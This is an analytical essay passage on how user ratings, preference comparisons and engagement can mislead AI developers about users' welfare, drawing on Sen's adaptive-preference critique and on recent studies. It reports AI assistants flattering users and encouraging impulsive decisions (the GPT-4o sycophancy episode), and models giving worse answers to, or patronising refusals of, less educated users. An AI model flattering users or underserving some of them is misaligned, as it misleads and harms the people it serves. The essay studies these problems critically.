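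The experts thought equal weights, which the UN's Human Development Index uses, were easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". Weights from public consultations make value judgements explicit, but depend on how the organisers frame the questions and who gets heard. Weights can also come from surveys, for example by calculating how much each condition affects people's life satisfaction. But, as with equivalent income, health will get too little weight if people have got used to being ill, so even an index built entirely from objective indicators could undervalue health.

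Governments have not yet settled the matter. The United Nations (2026) reports that Spain, which is co-leading the negotiations with Malaysia, circulated a paper in September after receiving more than 160 submissions. Some proposed no headline number, others a few, and others a single index. Talks resumed in November and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain tracks 59 indicators of well-being.

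## What do ratings and engagement miss about users' welfare?

Governments are still negotiating how much people's reported satisfaction should count. Companies that make AI assistants already use such reports to train new versions and decide which ones to release. These companies also have less to check the reports against. Researchers in Udaipur could weigh the villagers, but an AI developer mostly sees what people type and which buttons they press.

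### Ratings, comparisons and use

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests each new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users before release and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use. These signals roughly match Sen's three senses of utility.

A rating is a report of satisfaction, like an answer to a life satisfaction survey. Developers can use ratings in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer scores the model's answers to a prompt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI says its scores take account of whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, as well as whether users like them.

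Comparisons are closest to desire. Someone who compares two answers says which one she wants, and if she keeps picking the same kind, we can infer that she wants it strongly. She is also making a choice, but unlike a shopper she gives nothing up, and she may never use either answer. Nobody could compare all the answers that training requires, so developers usually train a "reward model" to predict these preferences, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The people who make the comparisons are often hired annotators, who may differ a good deal from the assistant's ordinary users.

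Engagement means how long people use a product, how many messages they send and whether they come back. An economist would treat it as a choice, since a person who opens the assistant could have done something else. Engagement mostly affects product decisions, for example through A/B tests, in which the developer gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one.

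Developers also rely on accuracy tests, expert testers and written principles for how a model should behave. Sen's critique applies to developers only to the extent that users' ratings and engagement determine what they train or release.

### How low expectations raise ratings

Suppose that users rate an assistant from 1 to 5, and that each rating equals 3 plus the quality of the answers minus the quality the user expected. The assistant answers well in English but badly in another language, whose speakers have never had a good assistant.

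| | Quality | Expected quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Other language | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| English, a year after an improvement | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Other language, a year later | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A developer who follows the ratings will improve the English service, although it is already much better. A year later, both groups have come to expect the service they get, and both give it a 3, although the gap in quality has grown from 2 points to 3. As in Sen's households, the result of one round has made the next more unequal.

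Real ratings depend on mood, topic and much else. The problem also arises only when the developer compares levels of satisfaction between groups. If it tested a one-point improvement in each language, ratings would rise by one point in both, whatever the users had expected. Bina, similarly, was highly satisfied but still gained a lot from a food parcel. Low expectations are therefore less of a problem when a developer chooses between two versions for the same users than when it decides whose service to work on. The test has to be quick, though. The Latin American families lost most of their extra satisfaction within 24 months of getting a house, and users may get used to better answers much sooner.

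Developers also influence what users expect. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help to form the preferences that developers treat as fixed targets. A company could raise its ratings by teaching its users to expect less, without improving anything.

### What comparisons cancel

A user who compares two answers has the same expectation, *x*, for both. If the answers have qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂, she would rate them at 3 + *q*₁ − *x* and 3 + *q*₂ − *x* by the same formula. The difference is *q*₁ − *q*₂, so her expectation cancels out, much as cheerfulness does in calculations of equivalent income.

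Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain along with its side effects. If *r*(A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so subtracting the same expectation from both doesn't change the probability.

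Asking a user to choose between two answers can't show that she lacks something neither answer offers. Suppose Gwen, who has no doctor, asks about a cough. Both answers tell her to rest and drink plenty of water, and she picks the friendlier one. Neither asks how long she has been coughing, which a doctor would want to know. She doesn't miss the question, and her choice doesn't show whether an answer that asked it would have been better for her.

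Other people's comparisons may help Gwen. Halpern and his co-authors note that a reward model has to generalise to answers, prompts and people outside its training data. If Hana, whose sister is a nurse, prefers answers that ask how long the cough has lasted, the reward model may learn to score such answers highly for Gwen too. This generalisation, which has no equivalent in a satisfaction survey, works only if enough people like Hana compare such answers, and if what suits Hana also suits Gwen.

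### Weak preferences in pooled data

Pooling can also work against people like Gwen. Suppose half the annotators prefer technical answers to plain ones by 2 points, so they choose the technical answer 88% of the time. The other half need plain answers just as much, but they are so used to answers they can't follow that they prefer plain ones by only 0.5 points and choose the technical answer 38% of the time.

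Overall, annotators prefer the technical answer in about 63% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.53 points higher. If both halves of the annotators had equally strong preferences, the scores would be equal. With their actual preferences, the people who need plain answers would have to make up about 76% of the annotators for the scores to be equal.

Training can magnify this gap. The standard method multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is a number the developer chooses. If *β* is 5, a gap of 0.53 makes the technical answer about 14 times as likely, relative to the plain one, as it was before training. Halpern and his co-authors add that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training, which would turn a 63 to 37 split into a unanimous vote.

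The formula's usual justification does not allow for annotators with different needs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the formula by assuming that annotators differ only by a random bias around a shared judgement. That assumption fits careless mistakes better than lasting disagreements. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes some newer methods that estimate how consistent each annotator is and give less weight to the inconsistent ones. These methods would reduce the influence of people who click at random, but also, potentially, that of people with weak preferences, whose choices look inconsistent too.

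It is wrong to count people for less when they care less only because they have stopped hoping for an answer they can use. Sen made the same point about the poor woman who has given up hope of schooling for her daughter. A defender of desire theories might argue that people who care less should count for less, and that seems right when little is at stake, as in a choice between two greetings.

### High use and few alternatives

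Gwen might ask the assistant about her health twenty times a month, while Hana asks it twice and otherwise phones her sister. Judged by engagement, the assistant serves Gwen ten times as well as Hana. If a free clinic opened near Gwen and she began to ask only five times a month, the developer would see a loss, although she would be better off. An economist would have made the same kind of mistake by treating the years Vasanti stayed with her husband as evidence of her welfare.

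Some heavy users seem to be in Gwen's position. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, using software that summarised them without showing researchers the text. They found 3,850 with signs of moderate or severe reliance on the assistant. Judging by the summaries, about a quarter of these users had lost, rejected or never had working support from other people. Most had some support with gaps that the assistant filled, and a smaller share had plenty.

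Their heavy use isn't necessarily bad for them. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, an assistant that explains an eviction letter may be the most useful thing on her phone. But we can't tell from the number of messages she sends whether the assistant is good or her other options are worse.

Loneliness is a useful test because the assistant could reduce it by providing company or increase it by taking the place of people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have led to more use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't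 tell from it what would have happened without one.

Trials with a comparison group have found smaller effects. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness among the 183 participants, and that the word games were more habit-forming.

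*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial, in which 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). The 14-day group also saw others in person more often. Some in that group said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues instead of asking the AI.

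These people had been choosing to use ChatGPT every day, so an engagement metric would have counted them as well served. The trial suggests that this use harmed them slightly socially, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably change, so the loss of welfare was not large. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), but correcting for this gave similar results. The study also excluded anyone unwilling to stop for $40 a week, so it may have missed the most attached users.

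### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

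OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

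Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed, because the company changed several things in the same update. It thought the changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. After the release, OpenAI monitored users' feedback, among other things, before withdrawing the update, so feedback was still useful, at least as a source of complaints.

Experiments show why flattery can score well on ratings and engagement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A 2025 version of the paper describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were in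 the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Asking users to compare answers instead of rating them would not remove the effect of flattery. Suppose a rating equals 3 plus quality minus expectation plus flattery. When a user compares two answers, her expectation is the same for both and cancels out, but any difference in flattery remains.

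Sharma and his co-authors looked for similar effects in real conversations. They called a conversation potentially disempowering if it might lead users to form false beliefs, to adopt values that weren't their own, or to act against their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

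Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up than average when the potential for harm was moderate or severe. Users who had apparently gone on to act against their values, or make judgements that were not their own, rated the conversations below average, often because they regretted it. But users who had apparently come to hold false beliefs still rated them above average. They are like the villagers who didn't know they were ill, since someone who believes a false theory has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it.

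This evidence is suggestive, but users who press the thumbs buttons may not be typical, and the researchers used another AI model to identify potentially harmful conversations. They also could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

They tested a reward model directly, using 360 invented prompts designed to invite potentially disempowering answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring ones. These included about as many potentially disempowering answers as a random selection would have. So reward models do not necessarily favour such answers, as users seem to, but this one, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, did little to discourage them.

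### Poorer answers for some users

Low expectations would matter most to people who get worse answers than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three AI models multiple-choice questions along with a short description of the person asking. On questions about common misconceptions, all three answered less accurately when the person was described as having little education or limited English. An early version of Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreigners, against 3.6% with no description. Its refusals to less educated users often mocked or patronised them.

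All three models are long out of date, and some of the descriptions were caricatures. The study is better evidence that developers can release such a model than that current models behave this way. Poole-Dayan and her co-authors suggested, but didn't test, that human ratings might be partly responsible, because people who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe.

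In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 newer models by translating real requests from Chinese into better or worse English. They scored the English from 1 to 4 on features such as spelling, vocabulary and how well it developed its ideas. Each extra point on a feature raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for making a model ten times larger. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they tended to answer thinly developed requests with thinly developed text.

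Some of this gap may be unavoidable, since a human expert would also give a worse answer to a vague request. The scores came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with people, and the study covered only the first answer in each conversation. But people with limited English are the ones who may need help with an English letter, and they are badly placed to notice that it is weak. If they were satisfied with it, that would be because they didn't know its flaws, and comparing two weak letters would not reveal the problem.

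An assistant can help a user a great deal even if it gives her worse answers than it gives others. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) found that, among students learning English, more advanced models helped the weakest writers most. In the lower-ranked groups, students with the newer models often scored nearly twice as high as similarly ranked students who had used older ones. The students with newer and older models took part at different times, so they may have differed in other ways. If the result holds, a weak writer could gain more from the assistant than a fluent one while still getting worse answers, and she might give it a higher rating. Her rating would accurately reflect how much the assistant had helped her, but it would be a poor guide to which users need better service.

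Experience may also matter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations. Anthropic's researchers warned that this may be because skilled users signed up earlier.

### Has anyone measured adaptation?

Flattery, dependence and adaptation can all produce a satisfied user who keeps coming back, but they would respond differently if her situation changed.

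| | Why the signals look good | If she saw a better answer | If she had someone else to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The answer pleases her more than it helps | She might still prefer the flattering one | She might still prefer the assistant |
| Dependence | She has no one else to ask, or has stopped asking | She would probably welcome it | She might use the assistant less |
| Adaptation | She has learnt to expect little | She might become dissatisfied with what she had before | She might discover how little she had been getting |

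Much of the published evidence concerns flattery and dependence. Zhao and her co-authors came closest to measuring adaptation when they found that loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. The amount of daily use made no difference. A questionnaire detected these people's loneliness, so their feelings had not adapted to it, though long use may change people's routines until they no longer notice how rarely they ask anyone else for help. A developer who looked only at their use would have missed the problem, but might have found it by asking whether they were lonely.

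Direct evidence would require tracking the same people's ratings and expectations over time, along with an independent check on the quality of the answers they receive. Nobody seems to have collected all three. Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of answers but had no ratings from the people who would receive them, while Sharma and colleagues had users' ratings but not their expectations.

AI users probably adapt less than the people Sen had in mind. A dissatisfied user can switch to another assistant in minutes, while Vasanti could not leave her marriage so easily. Chatbots like ChatGPT became widely available only in late 2022, so people have not had a lifetime to get used to bad ones. Rapid improvement also tends to raise users' expectations, so many ratings may understate the quality of the answers.

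But the freedom to leave can distort ratings. Suppose 60 of an assistant's 100 users rate it at 4 and 40 rate it at 2, for an average of 3.2. If the 40 dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to 4, although no answer has improved. The developer can see that 40 people have left but can't ask them for ratings, and the average still includes the users for whom staying was worst. People who don't know of a better assistant, or can't pay for one, are less likely to leave.

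Low expectations can also come from experiences outside AI. Someone who has spent her life with closed clinics or doctors who didn't listen may be delighted by an assistant that answers politely and at once, even if its medical advice is poor. Her ratings would then reveal as little about the quality of the advice as patients' reports did in Udaipur. Sen's critique seems most likely to apply to AI in cases like this.

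## What could AI developers measure instead?

AI developers already say they want more than satisfied users. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to what Sen means by capability.

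Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI also rejects a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because this risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its guess about her later view as a decision she has made. OpenAI lets the model use a user's informed desire as a reason to speak up, but not to overrule her.

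Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection, so someone who just wants working code doesn't need a programming lesson. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

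These statements describe how models should behave, and a company can't tell from them whether its users end up better off. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. To find out whether an assistant strengthens people's ability to act for themselves, someone has to measure something about those people.

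### Proposals for a different target

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) makes the most explicit use of Sen and Nussbaum's ideas. It defines *Q* as all the lives a person could lead, given her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in, and *Q*\* as the part of *Q* in which she reaches a minimum level of every basic capability on Nussbaum's list. An AI system gives her only a weak benefit if it adds trivial options to *Q*, as a smart speaker does for most people by letting them play music without picking up a phone. It gives her a meaningful benefit if it improves *Q*\* or helps her pursue the life she values on reflection. An example is a meal planner that lets an older woman with a failing memory keep living independently.

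Suppose Gwen has a cough and no doctor. A friendlier answer from her AI assistant is a weak benefit, while an answer that gets her to a free clinic is a meaningful one, even if she had never thought of going. People may scale down their life plans to fit their poverty, which makes those plans easy to serve. London and Heidari's basic minimums matter here because they don't depend on what a person wants.

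Their formula fails to count some gains for deprived people. It counts an improvement in *Q*\* only if some option in the new *Q*\* is better than some option in the old one. Someone who can't get enough to eat whatever she does has no options in the old *Q*\*, so the formula doesn't count her first decent meal as an improvement, although London and Heidari say that lifting people above a minimum is the most significant kind of benefit. A developer could fix this by also recording how many minimums a person misses and by how much, as the MPI's deprivation score roughly does.

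*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies capability ideas to an economy in which AI can do much of the work that people are now paid to do. Ruan defines the value of a system as its contribution to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. Under this definition, it matters who gains, and a large gain in one area can't make up for a critical shortfall in another. Price, profit and GDP remain useful but partial signals. Ruan also warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, in which case its users' choices are poor evidence that it benefits them.

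*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should aim for AI systems that meet the standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than systems that satisfy preferences. It cites Sen and Nussbaum on people whose preferences adapt to oppressive conditions, and argues that the adapted preferences are no better informed than the ones they replaced. Everyone with a stake in a system, the paper argues, should help negotiate its standards. On this account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, and helps her make an informed choice when her options are hard to compare.

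Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators already usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for themselves. If so, developers have good reason to choose annotators who can judge these qualities well. A nurse, for example, can judge an answer about Gwen's cough better than Gwen can. For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most affected, partly because they tend to know more about it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that developers fix these judgements when they collect them, so a model keeps relying on old judgements while its users change. If Gwen learns to expect better answers, her earlier choices will still count until the developer collects new ones.

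*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers record why people want things, because choices mix a person's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. A user's wish for connection becomes "engagement" for a recommendation system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors, and each step loses some information about what the user wanted. The paper proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions that would separate lasting values from passing wants. An assistant that used one might learn that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy more than the longest possible life.

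They also want to distinguish people who change their values after reflection from people whose values erode under pressure. That distinction would help with someone whose ambitions have shrunk, but less with someone who never had any, because there is no change to detect.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. Flourishing here covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. To avoid paternalism, the paper proposes that users and communities choose the goals. People who have learnt to want little would then choose modest goals, and life satisfaction has some of the same problems as utility metrics. But a developer could measure health and relationships separately from life satisfaction.

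| Proposal | What to measure | Who would measure it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London and Heidari | Whether a system helps people reach basic minimums or pursue the lives they value | Designers, with the people affected | Not yet; they leave empirical work for later and don't want anyone to automate their criteria |
| Ruan | Gains in lasting capabilities, compared with having no such system | Firms, governments and investors | Not yet; Ruan leaves calibration for later |
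| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Whether answers meet agreed standards for a good assistant | Annotators, using standards that stakeholders negotiate | Partly; developers already use judgements of helpfulness and written principles |
| Edelman and colleagues | What people value and why | Developers and public institutions | A few early versions; "still mostly theoretical" |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Several aspects of flourishing | Developers, with users choosing the goals | It is mainly a research agenda |

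*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) is closer to practice, since it applies the capability approach to ethical audits of medical AI tools. But most of this work identifies what developers should care about without explaining how to measure it. Education researchers have gone further in measuring capabilities, because schools already test people.

### Testing people without the assistant

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what high school pupils in Turkey could do alone after some had practised with chatbots. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils studying mathematics. One group practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input to give hints without handing over the answers. The rest had only ordinary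 resources such as textbooks. All the pupils then took an exam on the same material without AI.

| | Practice problems solved, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group | What pupils believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower | They had not learnt any less |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same | They had done better in the exam |

If a company had judged the chatbots by practice scores, it would have ranked the tutor first, the ordinary chatbot second and the textbooks last. But on the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worst, and those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had used textbooks. Asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake, because those who had learnt less didn't notice. They were like people whose illness has no symptoms, and nothing suggests that deprivation had lowered their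 expectations.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most pupils with GPT Base just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would probably raise practice scores further. But pupils might copy even more readily from a chatbot they had good reason to trust, so it is hard to say whether their exam results would improve.

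In London and Heidari's model, a pupil's performance depends on both her resources, which include the chatbot, and her own characteristics, which include her skill at mathematics. During practice, the chatbot can make up for weaker skill. Pupils take the exam without it, so the exam measures the skill they have on their own. Giving chatbots to only some pupils then shows whether the chatbot caused the difference in exam results.

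Testing what users can do without the assistant doesn't suit every use of AI. Someone who asks for a translation of her landlord's letter wants to know what it says, and the assistant hasn't failed if she still can't read the language afterwards. Calculators have weakened many people's long division with little harm. An unaided test makes most sense when the skill is part of what the user wanted, as it is at school, or when she may lose access to the assistant. Poorer users are more likely to lose access, since they may not be able to pay if the price goes up. A developer could test these users with and without the assistant and report both results.

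### A practical set of measures

Outside schools, few uses of an assistant come with an exam that measures the result. A developer could still follow up with a random sample of consenting users to find out what happened after the conversation, such as whether a landlord withdrew an eviction notice or a cough turned out to need treatment. For health questions, a clinician could examine some of the users, much as researchers weighed people in Udaipur. The best time to do this is during an A/B test, so that the developer can compare outcomes between the two versions.

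The developer should also report results separately for different groups, because an average can rise while the worst-served users do worse. Suppose 90% of users write in English and 10% in another language. A new version solves 74% of the English speakers' problems, up from 70%, but only 40% of the other group's, down from 50%. The overall rate still rises from 68% to 70.6%. It is probably most useful to separate out groups that have reason to expect little, such as people with little schooling, limited English or no doctor.

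The developer's choice of comparison also matters. Ruan's comparison with having no such system is right for deciding whether the assistant does any good, but it makes a mediocre assistant look excellent to anyone who had nothing before. Suppose we could count how many of 100 people like Gwen, and how many of 100 people like Hana, whose sister is a nurse, get the right treatment.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | With a good clinic | Gain from the assistant | Remaining gap |
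|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like Gwen | 20 | 50 | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| People like Hana | 80 | 85 | 90 | 5 | 5 |

The assistant helps people like Gwen six times as much, and the company could truthfully advertise this. But half of them still don't get the right treatment, and only the comparison with the clinic makes that obvious. If developers measured only the gain, Gwen's poor circumstances would lower the standard, much as her low expectations do when she gives the assistant five stars. The comparison is useful even if she can't use the clinic, because it shows what she is missing. Where no outside service is clearly better, developers could compare the assistant with a panel of experts who have plenty of time.

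Finally, developers could ask for ratings after users have seen something better. Gwen could read a nurse's answer to her question about the cough, then rate the assistant's answer. If the developer randomly chose half the users to rate before seeing the nurse's answer, the difference between the two groups would show how much ratings depended on not knowing what else was possible. If those who rated before averaged 4.2 out of 5 and those who rated after averaged 3.1, low expectations might account for about a point. The usual side-by-side comparison can miss this effect because both answers may leave out the same thing.

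Mill and Nussbaum both gave special weight to people who had experienced more than one way of living, and this would be a small version of the same idea. However, some users will find out that they have been getting poor advice and still have nowhere else to go, so the developer ought to have an improvement in mind before it asks. This method also won't detect flattery, which some users may still prefer.

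### Objections

More than a billion people use stand-alone AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, so a list of important capabilities chosen by one large developer could affect people in almost every country. Nussbaum wrote her list for constitutions, which citizens can debate and amend, but nobody elected the staff of an AI company, and their idea of a good life may be narrower than they realise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a single powerful system built to serve everyone's combined preferences is more likely to end in a tyranny of its creators' values.

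There is already some public scrutiny. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". But publishing a document gives people much less influence than letting them decide what goes in it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs.

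The objection applies to ratings too, since a company that trains its models on thumbs-up has also chosen a target for its users. A developer can measure a good deal without a list by checking whether people succeeded at what they came to do. That covers the eviction letter, but not Gwen if she only ever asks for something to soothe her throat. For cases like hers, somebody has to say that health matters. A short list of things that almost nobody wants to go without seems defensible, particularly if the company only uses it to look for failures and doesn't push anyone to use the capabilities on it. Opening the list to public consultation would help, though people may ask for as little as they have learnt to expect.

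Privacy is a harder problem in practice. To follow up Gwen's cough, a company has to contact her about her health, and to break down its results by schooling or income, it has to collect facts that many users would rather keep private. London and Heidari describe a relative who installs a monitoring system to protect an older person who cares more about privacy than safety, and they call this unjustified paternalism. A company that tracked its users' lives for their own good would be doing much the same. Asking for consent avoids this but biases the sample, because people who are in debt or afraid of being deported have good reasons to refuse, and they may be the worst served. An independent research group that kept the answers from the company might persuade some of them to take part.

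Cost should not be a major obstacle, at least for the largest companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 65%, a developer needs to follow up about 1,500 users of each version. At an assumed $50 a person, comparing two versions would cost $150,000, or $1.5 million if done separately for ten groups. Time is the bigger constraint. Thumbs-up ratings arrive within hours, but an eviction case can take months, so checking outcomes before every small update would be impractical. A developer could check them once or twice a year and before major changes.

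The new measures can also be gamed. Edelman and colleagues mention schools, where political pressure to raise test scores crowds out aims such as creativity. A company that trained a tutor directly on exam results might get one that drills pupils for the exam. Companies can also pick groups and comparisons that make them look good, such as by reporting Gwen's gain but not the remaining gap. Keeping some measures out of training and using them only as checks would help, as would letting outsiders choose the groups and the comparison service. Neither step fully solves the problem, because a company that releases only the versions that score well on a check is still selecting for that score, though more slowly.

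### Why developers should keep asking users

Developers still have reason to collect ratings. Only Gwen knows whether an answer frightened her, or whether she wanted sympathy or a list of symptoms. A company that ignored her ratings would have to rely on its own idea of what is good for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat people's stated preferences as information about what matters, which seems a sensible way to treat ratings too.

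When people expect little, as the villagers in Udaipur did, their complaints are better evidence of their welfare than their satisfaction is. Developers can therefore treat low ratings from such users as an early warning, and they already have millions of ratings to search.

Checking outcomes for a few thousand people would also make everyone else's ratings more useful. Suppose the follow-up showed that answers rated 4 or 5 had solved the problem for 80% of users who had a doctor but only 55% of users who didn't. The developer would then know that a high rating was weaker evidence of a solved problem in the second group, and could allow for that when deciding whose service to improve. Health surveys make a similar adjustment with anchoring vignettes, but those use imaginary cases instead of real outcomes. The developer would have to repeat the follow-up regularly, since users' expectations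 will change as the assistants do.
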